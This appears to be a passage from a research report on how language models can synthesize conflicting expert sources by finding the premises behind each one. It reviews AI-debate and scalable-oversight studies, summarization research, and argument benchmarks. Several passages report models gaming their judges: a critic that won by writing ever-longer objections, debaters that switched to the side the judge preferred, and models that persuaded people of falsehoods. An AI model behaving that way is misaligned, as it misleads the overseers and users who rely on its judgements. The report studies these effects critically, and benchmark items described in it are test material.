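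"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. The first agent suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The case for Bali depended on the traveller being able to get there, and the judge might not have thought about this premise until an opponent denied it. The second agent can still answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

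A debate can also narrow a large dispute to a small one. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below a billion. A judge can't count them, but can ask for a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about 30 halvings, the agents disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Expert forecasts don't divide this neatly, but the copper exchange narrows in the same way, from the whole market to when three mines will open.

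A debate is short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest, so it may expose one premise and miss others. Irving and colleagues also worry that an argument may use premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. If A and B both assume that the market starts without a large surplus, neither has a reason to question it. Debate is therefore better at finding premises that divide the sources than premises they share, and a reader may need to know about both.

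Language models in 2018 could not debate well in words, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest agent and an agent committed in advance to a wrong digit took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

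### Judges who cannot see the source

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two models that had read the story debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. In a comparison condition, a single model advised the judge and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

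Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% with the lone adviser and 88% with a debate. Language-model judges answered 48%, 54% and 76% correctly. The model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to one reason from an earlier experiment, in which the lone adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can show the judge that evidence.

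*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. When the debate concerned an article hidden from the judges, they did best if they were allowed to read it themselves. On text tasks with no hidden article, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly, and it lowered the accuracy of a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

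A model that writes a synthesis can usually read every source, like the judge with full access to the material, so a debate is unlikely to give it much new information about their contents. A debate could still produce questions that the model would not have generated on its own, but Kenton and colleagues measured only whether judges chose the right answer, so their results don't show whether this happens.

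### Contested claims with an answer key

Two later studies tested debate on people who might begin with the wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

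| Accuracy of human judges | Before and after a lone adviser | Before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, but the lone adviser didn't. The larger gain in the second study needs some caution, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing and might have risen towards it anyway.

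Results varied widely when language models were the judges. In the 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

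### Questions without an answer key

When someone has to synthesize expert forecasts, the correct answers aren't yet known, and for some disputes over values they never will be. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. For each question, they varied which models debated, which side each took and the order in which the judge read the arguments. On average, the judge still chose the same side about 84% of the time. They think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. One side may also have often had the better case, which is hard to rule out when the correct answers aren't known.

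When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. When debaters could choose a side and had a description of the judge's views, they often abandoned their earlier position and argued for the one the judge seemed to prefer. Anyone running a debate between sources should therefore assign each model its source, have both models write at the same time, and tell them nothing about the reader's opinions.

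In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) compared how five models handle questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends, or whether parallel universes exist. The questions came from their No-Consensus Benchmark, which draws on ten datasets. The models answered the questions directly, judged pairs of written arguments, and judged debates between copies of themselves. In every role, they could respond neutrally by calling the question debatable or declaring a tie.

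The models were mostly neutral when they answered directly, but took sides as judges. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two written arguments than when they answered directly, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged a debate. The choice of debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Averaged over all the datasets, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%.

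The roles are not fully comparable, because a model can find a question debatable and still think one of two essays about it is better argued. Neutrality isn't always good either, since a tie can be a form of hedging. All five models are also now old. Still, the results show the risk in asking a model who won. If the third model in the copper debate had to choose between A and B, it would probably take a side, and its choice might reflect its own leanings more than the facts about copper. Asking it only to list the claims each side had to defend avoids this problem.

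### Debating which premise is missing

The experiment closest to this report's subject is in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (2025), a workshop paper on argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments. Ku, Shin and colleagues gave models a claim, a reason and two candidate premises, only one of which correctly links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that young people's votes matter, the reason is that all votes matter, and the candidate premises are that many young people vote and that many don't.

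The test set had 444 items, and all the debaters were copies of GPT-4o mini. In one version, each copy chose the premise it found more convincing and defended it. In the other, the researchers assigned each copy a premise. The debate ended when the copies agreed. If they had not agreed after ten rounds, the item counted as wrong.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 79.3% |
| Debate, models choose their premise, speaking in turn | 86.9% |
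| Debate, models choose their premise, writing at the same time | 84.5% |
| Debate, assigned premises, speaking in turn | 69.8% |
| Debate, assigned premises, writing at the same time | 72.1% |

The best version of the debate corrected 49 of the single model's errors and introduced 15 new ones. Assigning premises to the models did more harm than good. Models defended weak premises emphatically and sometimes persuaded their opponent to accept the wrong answer.

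Ku and colleagues credit the gain to models revising their views in response to each other. More rounds of debate made no significant difference, which fits that explanation. But they did not compare the debate with a vote among several independent answers, and their printed prompts explain the task more fully to the debaters than to the single model. Part of the gain could therefore come from combining several answers or from the fuller instructions. Choosing between two given premises is also much easier than thinking of one, and a model synthesizing sources has to come up with a premise like "the mines will open late" itself.

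Because assigned premises cause harm, a debate between sources should require each model to represent its own source, but not to defend a fixed theory of what that source assumed. The model arguing for A, for example, should be free to concede that A's forecast doesn't depend on a strike, or that it does depend on the mines.

### How the wish to win gets in the way

A debater trained to win may distort the other source's argument to make it easier to attack, or add evidence that its own source never cited. If the third model copied either into its list, the synthesis would misrepresent the source involved.

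Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, observed this kind of behaviour. Pairs of models had to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained an error. The researchers compared three sets of instructions:

- Compete: each model defends an assigned verdict and tries to convince a judge.
- Seek consensus: the models try to agree.
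- Collaborate: each model adds evidence that the other missed, accepts the other's correct points and keeps real disagreements in view for the judge.

They scored the results with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every error. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two of the pairs.

| | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
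| Compete | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Seek consensus | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Collaborate | 83.5 | 79.4 |

Competing models misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Models that sought consensus repeated each other, and the stronger one sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. Collaboration worked best of the three approaches, but GPT-4o mini still did worse with a much weaker partner than it did alone. The collaborative instructions also required each model to quote exactly and look for faults in its own claims, so cooperation may not explain the whole advantage.

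Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why competition doesn't guarantee an informative debate. If debaters care only about the verdict and face no penalty for false statements, both may say whatever sounds convincing, whether or not it is true. A perfectly rational judge would then learn nothing from the debate and rely on what it already knew. This is a worst case, and they note that it is compatible with the good results of 2024.

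Real judges can end up worse off than that, because style sways them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions in front of a weaker judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic. The limits also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

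*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models misled people too. When participants had little confidence in their own answers, the models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. Someone who turns to a synthesis because they don't know the copper market also has little confidence in their own answers, so it is safer to show them the checked list of premises than the debate itself.

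### When to search together instead

For most syntheses, a cooperative search is probably better than a debate, because the model writing the synthesis can read both sources and doesn't need to pick a winner. In a cooperative search, each model looks for the cruxes in the source it represents, much as two people do in a double crux conversation. The model representing source A has no reason to exaggerate source B's assumptions or hide source A's.

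The models need instructions to find the source of their disagreement, not to reach agreement. Two models told to reach a consensus on copper might settle on 50%, which is averaging again. Using models from different companies also helps, because they tend to make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated that if a pair of models always chose the right verdict when either one had it, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. Actual collaboration reduced errors by much less.

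Debate is more useful when the sources are too long for the synthesizer to read in full. The synthesizer is then in the same position as the judges in the story experiment. Debate may also help when an author had a reason to hide a weak premise, as in a sales forecast or a legal brief, because a cooperative partner might not challenge it firmly enough.

The two methods can also be combined. After a cooperative search produces a list of premises, a fresh model can try to show that each one fails Plumer's test. For A, it might argue that grid spending could cause a deficit even if all three mines opened on time. The premise about the mines comes off the list if the model can support this argument from A's text, but stays if the model has to invent a strike or a fourth grid project.

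## Writing the synthesis without averaging, taking sides or hedging

A model can find the right premises and still write a poor synthesis. It might work out that the copper forecasts depend on when three mines open, but still report "roughly even odds of a deficit" because readers of summaries often expect a single figure. Researchers have measured several ways a synthesis can lose the disagreement among its sources, even when the model has been given all of them.

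### How disagreement gets averaged away

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues tested in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024) whether summaries of film reviews and clinical trial reports reflect the overall balance of their sources. When they shuffled the sources, the tone of many film summaries changed, and so did whether summaries of the trials reported that a treatment worked, though neither should depend on reading order. For films with mixed reviews, they also deleted the positive or the negative reviews a tenth at a time. The summaries usually changed too little until the mix had changed a great deal. The tone of GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the critics' scores for the full sets of reviews, but at only 0.68 with the mix of reviews in the altered sets.

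Those models are old, but the study also shows how easily averaging becomes the goal. DeYoung and colleagues assumed that a good summary reflects a weighted mean of its sources. That assumption suits film scores, or trials that measure the same effect of the same drug. The copper forecasts differ because of an opening date, not random error around a common value, so a weighted mean doesn't suit them. Their remedy has the same limitation. It generates several summaries, keeps one that matches the expected overall result, and publishes nothing if none does. This rule withheld 45% of GPT-4's medical summaries.

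Minority views can also drop out. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, collected ten news articles on each of 245 stories and listed questions that the articles answered differently. About 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles, so checking every sentence would have turned up few errors, but the summaries covered only 37% of the differing answers.

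In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) combined the sources with a formula instead of a language model. They extracted each critic's verdict on seven aspects of a film, such as plot, script and pacing. They then used belief merging, a technique from logic, to find the set of verdicts that disagreed least with all the critics taken together. A language model only put the result into words.

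For yes-or-no answers, the distance d(w, c) between a set of answers w and a source c is the number of questions on which they differ. The total distance is the sum over all n sources:

D(w) = d(w, c₁) + d(w, c₂) + … + d(w, cₙ)

The merged result is the set of answers with the smallest total. Suppose a third analyst, C, joins the copper dispute, and all three agree that there will be a deficit if the mines are late and power-grid demand is high, but not otherwise.

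| | Will the mines be late? | Will grid demand be high? | Will there be a deficit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |

A's answers differ from B's on two questions and from C's on two, for a total distance of 4. B's and C's answers each have a total of 4 as well. The answers "yes, yes, no" differ from each analyst's on just one question, for a total of 3, the smallest possible. The merged result is therefore that the mines will be late, grid demand will be high, and there will be no deficit. No analyst holds that combination, and all three would call it a contradiction.

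Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but with yes-or-no answers their formula gives the majority view on each question. Each question adds to the total separately, so choosing the more popular answer each time always gives the smallest total. The general method can also enforce a rule, such as that there is a deficit if and only if both conditions hold. The three analysts' positions then tie at 4, and the procedure averages them into a two-thirds chance that the mines are late, a two-thirds chance of high demand, and a one-third chance of a deficit. This is more consistent but still a compromise, and it doesn't show what each analyst's forecast depends on.

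In the film study, belief merging helped small models a great deal. An LLM judge scored how clearly each summary expressed disagreement among critics. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.2 out of 10 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.4 with belief merging, while GPT-5 fell from 6.7 to 5.1. Llama's first score was low partly because it sometimes wrote program code instead of a summary. The 6.4 may be too high, because the model writing the summary works from a merged result that normally contains one verdict per aspect of the film and so omits any disagreement about, say, the script. The judge may have given credit for sentences such as "strong performances, but a weak script", which contrast two aspects of the film rather than two critics' opinions.

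The merged verdicts also contain no premises, so a reader learns that the script is weak but not what the critics who liked it were looking for. The design's practice of settling the content before a model writes any prose is still worth keeping. For a synthesis, that content should be the list of premises and what each source concludes from them.

### Giving way to the expert

A model may take a side because one source sounds more authoritative. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, had five models answer 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. They then told each model that another assistant disagreed, without giving that assistant's reasons, and in some cases added that it specialized in the field. When the supposed specialist disagreed, all five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage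 points.

Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong, so Tang and Lin worked out when revision pays. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, h the share of right answers that the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). To improve, a model that starts at 90% accuracy has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In a version where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8%. It corrected 70% of its errors but also abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

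Prestige explains only part of this. GPT-4o mini gave up 16.9% of its right answers when a specialist assistant disagreed and 10.0% when an anonymous one did. But Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer less often with the specialist and was more accurate. In the cleanest comparison, the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave the same argument, word for word. The specialist label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often, and four newer models 2.0 points more often on average. Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost none.

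Models also respond to signs of low reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when told that the expert "may be wrong". Telling models to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change reduced harmful revisions from 171 to 76 across three models, but this helped much less when the other side offered an argument, as expert reports nearly always do.

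These models were defending their own answers, so the size of the effect may differ when a model compares two sources. It still seems sensible to remove names, titles and employers before a model reconstructs the arguments, and restore them in the finished synthesis. Credentials can be evidence. If B has built mines for twenty years, B's date deserves more trust, but the synthesis should state the premise that this experience makes B a better judge of the schedule.

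### Losing the qualifications

A synthesis can misstate the disagreement before it compares anything, by making a source's conclusion broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three kinds of broadening:

- Dropping the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general.
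- Changing the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- Turning a finding into advice, so that "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in summaries by human experts. Results varied by model, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%.

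These models date from early 2025 or before. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possible cause that models treat unqualified claims as more credible than they should.

Overly broad conclusions are especially harmful when sources disagree. If a summary of the adult and child drug trials mentioned earlier omits the age groups, a model may look for a hidden premise to explain a conflict that the summary created. In the copper case, "A expects a shortage" omits the 70% and the year. To catch such omissions, the system can record whom or what each conclusion covers, when it applies and how likely it is according to the source, then compare the finished text with that record.

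### Why asking for balance isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be balanced. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that can test whether this works. A language model splits a response into separate claims and decides whether each source document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. This produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one other contradicts. The ratio score is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

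Suppose a synthesis of A and B reads: "Copper will probably run short next year. Spending on power grids is rising, and three new mines open in spring."

| Claim | A | B | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper will probably run short next year | Supports | Contradicts | Yes | 1/2 |
| Spending on power grids is rising | Supports | Irrelevant | No | 0 |
| Three new mines open in spring | Irrelevant | Supports | No | 0 |

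One claim in three is in conflict, so the count score is 0.33. The ratio score is (1/2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.17.

A hedged version might read "One analyst expects a deficit and another does not." Each report supports half of this claim and neither contradicts it, so both scores are a perfect 0. Adding that the analysts assume different opening dates would make the sentence far more useful, but it couldn't improve either score. ConflictScore can detect a conflict that the text doesn't acknowledge, but not a missing explanation.

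Liu and colleagues had models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. With no advice about conflict, GPT-5.4 Mini had a count score of 0.513 (lower is better). Its score was 0.504 with a short instruction to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and 0.502 with detailed rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts. Detailed rules made Qwen3-32B slightly worse, raising its score from 0.539 to 0.558.

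The prompts may have helped more than these scores suggest. Detailed rules encourage sentences like "A reports a deficit. B reports a surplus." If the measure splits these into two claims, it can count both as conflicts, even though a reader would see that the report covers both sides. Still, half of all claims remained in conflict, so a general request for balance is weakly effective at best.

Telling a model exactly where its sources conflict worked better than telling it only that someone disagrees. In another test, models used ten web pages per question to answer questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 84.9% right at first, 86.8% with an instruction to attend to the evidence, and 89.0% when it was shown the conflicts that ConflictScore had found in its first answer and tried again. Where there were conflicts, it corrected 74% of its wrong answers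 and changed 2.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is about 25, well above the 3.4 needed to keep accuracy from falling under Tang and Lin's formula. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it makes sense that a model revises more selectively when it is shown which documents conflict.

### A synthesis written around the premise

The copper synthesis in the first section named the premise that divides the analysts. A fuller version would also let the reader check it:

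> Whether copper runs short next year depends largely on when three new mines open. Analyst A puts the chance of a deficit at about 70%, "because spending on power grids is rising." This forecast depends on new mines not covering the added demand. A does not mention mines, so this premise is inferred. Analyst B puts the chance at about 31%, "because three new mines open in spring," but gives no evidence for that date. If the mines open late, the chance of a deficit is roughly 75%. If they open on time, it is roughly 20%. Neither analyst gives these two figures, which are estimates. The mining companies' next construction reports should show whether the spring date is realistic.

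Four choices make this version easier to check. They are proposals, and none of the experiments described here tested whether they help readers.

The first is to mark each premise as stated or inferred. Without the label, readers will assume that A wrote about the mines. If A later objects, readers may distrust the whole synthesis, even though the inference was sound.

Quoting the passage behind each premise lets the reader repeat the inference. When a premise is inferred, the source doesn't state it, so the synthesis should quote the stated reason that depends on it. Only the source's exact words should go inside the quotation marks, because a paraphrase there would falsely present an inference as something the source said.

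Next, the synthesis gives the conclusion under each answer to the crux. This replaces the average with two figures that a reader can use. It only works for a few premises at a time, since two yes-or-no cruxes produce four cases and five produce 32. When several premises each explain a little of the disagreement, the synthesis should work through the one or two that explain the most and list the rest, noting which way each would push the conclusion. It should also mention any large disagreement that would remain after the main crux was settled.

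Finally, the synthesis states what evidence would settle the question and, if possible, when that evidence is expected. A specific answer such as "the next construction reports" tells the reader where to look, which "more research is needed" does not. If the disagreement is about values, the synthesis can state instead that no evidence will settle it.

These additions make the text about three times as long as a hedged summary. A reader with little time can stop after the first sentence and the two conditional figures if the quotations and labels come below them.

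### When to commit to a conclusion

The fuller version still leaves out how likely the mines are to be late. A cable manufacturer that has to order copper this month can't wait for spring, and may know much less about mine construction than the model does. Withholding good evidence about the schedule would be hedging. Failing to choose a main conclusion was by far the most common error in the biomedical conflicts described earlier.

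Withholding a judgement can also create false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. Suppose B had seen photographs of the finished mines and A was relying on a rumour. Giving each position a paragraph of the same length and neutral tone would mislead readers, even if every sentence were true. Counting sources doesn't solve the problem, since ten articles may repeat one press release. Belief merging gives every source equal weight, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats a reliable document and a conspiracy website alike.

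The main argument against committing to a conclusion is that models have judged evidence poorly. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization whose volunteers assess medical research. Models were given the same studies as the reviewers and had to choose one of five answers: the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, its effect was uncertain, or there was too little data. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of 284 questions.

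The models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, and tended to choose a more definite answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models don't question weak studies as experts do. The gap between 92% and 41% is probably somewhat exaggerated, because DeepSeek V3 also decided what each study pointed to, so its misreadings would affect both measurements. A prompt that told models to grade the quality of each study did not solve the problem. Polzak and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the 2026 version, where they tested 25 models.

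*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tests how well models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. A panel of LLM judges compares each model's conclusion with the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 3.17 out of 5. Ha and colleagues then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote coherent but false conclusions and scored about 1, lower than the 1.3 to 2.1 they had scored from the title alone. The true and false conclusions scored almost the same on BERTScore, a common measure of textual similarity, so a developer relying on it would have missed the problem.

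It is unclear whether the models should have refused. Every abstract had been reversed in the same way, so the sources agreed with one another, and a model could object only by relying on its training over all of them. A model that did this readily would be dangerous when the new evidence was right and its training was out of date. A good synthesis could report what the sources claim and add that this contradicts earlier research. The models in both tests are several generations old, and current ones may accept sources less readily. Anyone building a synthesis system should check this before letting the model settle disputes between experts.

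Another reason for caution is that if thousands of people ask the same model about copper, a wrong judgement about the mines reaches all of them at once. When two analysts disagree, their readers can at least see that one of them is wrong.

The model can avoid much of this conflict by separating what follows from each premise from whether the premise is true. It can commit fully to the first. With the estimates above, the chance of a deficit is 0.20 + 0.55p, where p is the chance that the mines are late. This passes 50% when p is about 0.55. The model can therefore write, "A deficit is more likely than not if you think the mines are at least 55% likely to be late." This statement is definite and takes neither analyst's side, and the manufacturer can act on it.

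If the conclusion would be the same for every plausible value of p, the model should state the conclusion without estimating p. If it has evidence about the schedule that neither analyst mentioned, such as an announced delay, it should cite that evidence and say whether it raises or lowers p. If it has only an impression of which analyst sounds more convincing, it should leave p to the reader. It should label any estimate it gives as its own, not A's or B's.

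### What professions and developers ask for

The US intelligence community has had to write about uncertain forecasts for decades, and its rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI reissued in 2015, are similar to the four choices above. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement. The directive addresses false precision by assigning ranges of probability to terms such as "likely", and addresses hedging by telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

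Those rules cover an analyst's own assumptions. A model that combines other people's reports has to apply them to the assumptions of authors who may never have followed the rules, so labeling an assumption "inferred" matters more in a synthesis than in an intelligence report.

AI developers have written rules for a different problem, which is how a model that talks to millions of people should handle contested questions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models by default to describe significant views fairly, to give more weight to those with better support, and generally not to take a stance on moral questions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks for balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and asks Claude by default not to volunteer opinions on heated political topics. It also explicitly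 rejects false balance and asks Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

Both companies' rules mainly concern which views to present and when to choose between them. The hedged copper summary could arguably satisfy those rules, but it would fail the intelligence standard because it gives two forecasts without the assumption each depends on. A developer could add a requirement to state such assumptions to a model's instructions without weakening the rules on neutrality. On the prison sentence for the organizer of dog fights, for example, a model could explain that one side thinks punishment should deter crime and the other thinks it should repay a wrong, and say what each principle implies for the sentence, without endorsing either.

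## Testing whether a model has found the right premises

A synthesis that names the wrong premise can read just as well as one that names the right one. If a model wrongly wrote that the copper analysts disagree about how much copper the power grids need, few readers would notice. Anyone building a synthesis system therefore needs to measure four things.

| What to measure | How a synthesis of the copper forecasts could fail |
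|---|---|
| Did the model find the premises that the arguments need? | It never mentions when the mines will open |
| Do the arguments need the premises it lists? | It attributes to A the premise that warehouses hold little copper |
| Would each author accept them? | It has A expecting no new mine anywhere to open next year |
| Do they explain the disagreement? | It presents the effect of grid spending on copper use as the crux, though both analysts agree about it |

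A premise can pass some of these checks and fail others. The premise about grid spending, for example, fails only the last one. Existing tests mostly cover the first two checks, usually for one argument at a time.

### Choosing between two premises

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test in which each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate premises. In one item, the claim is that marijuana is not a gateway drug, and the reason is that milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The candidate premises are that milk is similar to marijuana and that milk is not marijuana. The reason supports the claim only if milk is similar to marijuana. This is a poor argument, but the test is only about which premise an argument depends on.

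The items come from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Crowd workers took the reason from a comment and wrote a premise that would make it support the opposite claim. They then changed the premise as little as possible to make the reason support the original claim. One commenter wanted to ban declawing because cats need their claws for defence. The premise "most house cats don't face enemies" makes that reason an argument against a ban, while "most house cats face enemies" makes it an argument for one. The wrong answer is therefore relevant and worded much like the right one.

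The finished set has 1,970 items. People answered 79.8% of a sample correctly on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning answered 90.9%. The best model in the original study scored 56%, and guessing would score 50%.

Two years later, the language model BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that it had enough world knowledge to do so well. They removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two candidate premises alone. The right premise depends on the claim, so the task can't be solved by reasoning from the premises alone. BERT's best run still scored 71%.

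The model had learned to rely on certain words. In 64% of all items, only one of the two candidates contained the word "not", and that candidate was correct in 61% of those items. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker cues, and a model could combine them.

Niven and Kao fixed the test by adding a reversed copy of every item. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, so the second premise becomes the right one. Each premise is now right in one item and wrong in the other, so a model can't choose correctly from the premise's wording alone. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

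Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair for BERT trained on the original items, with all their cues. When they also trained it on reversed items, it did better than chance, though they attribute this to further cues in the combinations of claims and premises.

Newer models score about as well as trained people. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B reached an F1 of 0.908 after seeing four solved examples. Ryu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters that scored 92.6%. But *ArgBench* used the original items, and Ryu and colleagues' test set has 444 items, the same number as the original test set, so cues could have inflated both results. The risk is smaller for Llama, which could hardly have learned the cues from four examples, although the items have been public for years and may have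 been in its training data. The debates between copies of GPT-4o mini described earlier also used 444 items of this form, so cues could have inflated those scores too.

A low score can also be poor evidence of whether a model can recognize a premise, because the model may have failed to follow the answer format or to finish its answer. Llama's F1 was 0.865 with no examples, but only 0.549 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Ajjour and colleagues found that Llama sometimes ignored the required answer format under that prompt. Another model, Qwen3 32B, ran out of space before answering 78% of the argument-reasoning questions, so they assigned it random answers to those.

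### Exam questions about assumptions

The exam questions in ReClor are harder and more varied. Of the 1,000 questions in its test set, 11.4% are about necessary assumptions and 3.0% are about sufficient ones.

One necessary-assumption question is about slash-and-burn farming, in which farmers burn a patch of forest, grow crops until the soil is exhausted, and move on to burn another. The passage concludes that tropical forests will eventually disappear for good. The right answer is that these forests don't regenerate well enough after burning. If they did, the farmers could keep moving without destroying the forest, so this premise passes Plumer's test. One wrong answer is that slash-and-burn suits the tropics particularly well, but the forests could disappear whether or not that is true.

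In one sufficient-assumption question, a geologist argues that a new method of forecasting earthquakes is unlikely to be useful because its predictions span two and a half points on the Richter scale, which can be the difference between a barely noticeable tremor and one that does serious damage. The right answer is that a method is unlikely to be useful unless it *always* tells these apart. This assumption makes the argument valid, but the geologist could hold a milder view, such as that a useful method must usually tell them apart. A model that is good at such questions could easily attribute too strong a premise to an author, so a developer should look at the scores for the two types of question separately.

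Another 3.0% of the questions are about what two speakers disagree on, which is closer to finding a crux. In one, Raphaela argues that forcing people to help others is wrong, so no government has the right to redistribute wealth through taxes. Edward replies that governments do have this right if they let people leave. The correct answer is that they disagree about whether any government that lets people leave has the right to redistribute wealth.

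That identifies the point of conflict without explaining it. Raphaela's argument also needs the premise that taxing people to redistribute wealth forces them to help others, which is one of the wrong answer choices. Edward might reject this premise on the grounds that people who are free to leave aren't forced, or accept it and think that this kind of force is acceptable. A good synthesis would point out that Edward's reply leaves both possibilities open, but a model gets no credit for that on a multiple-choice question.

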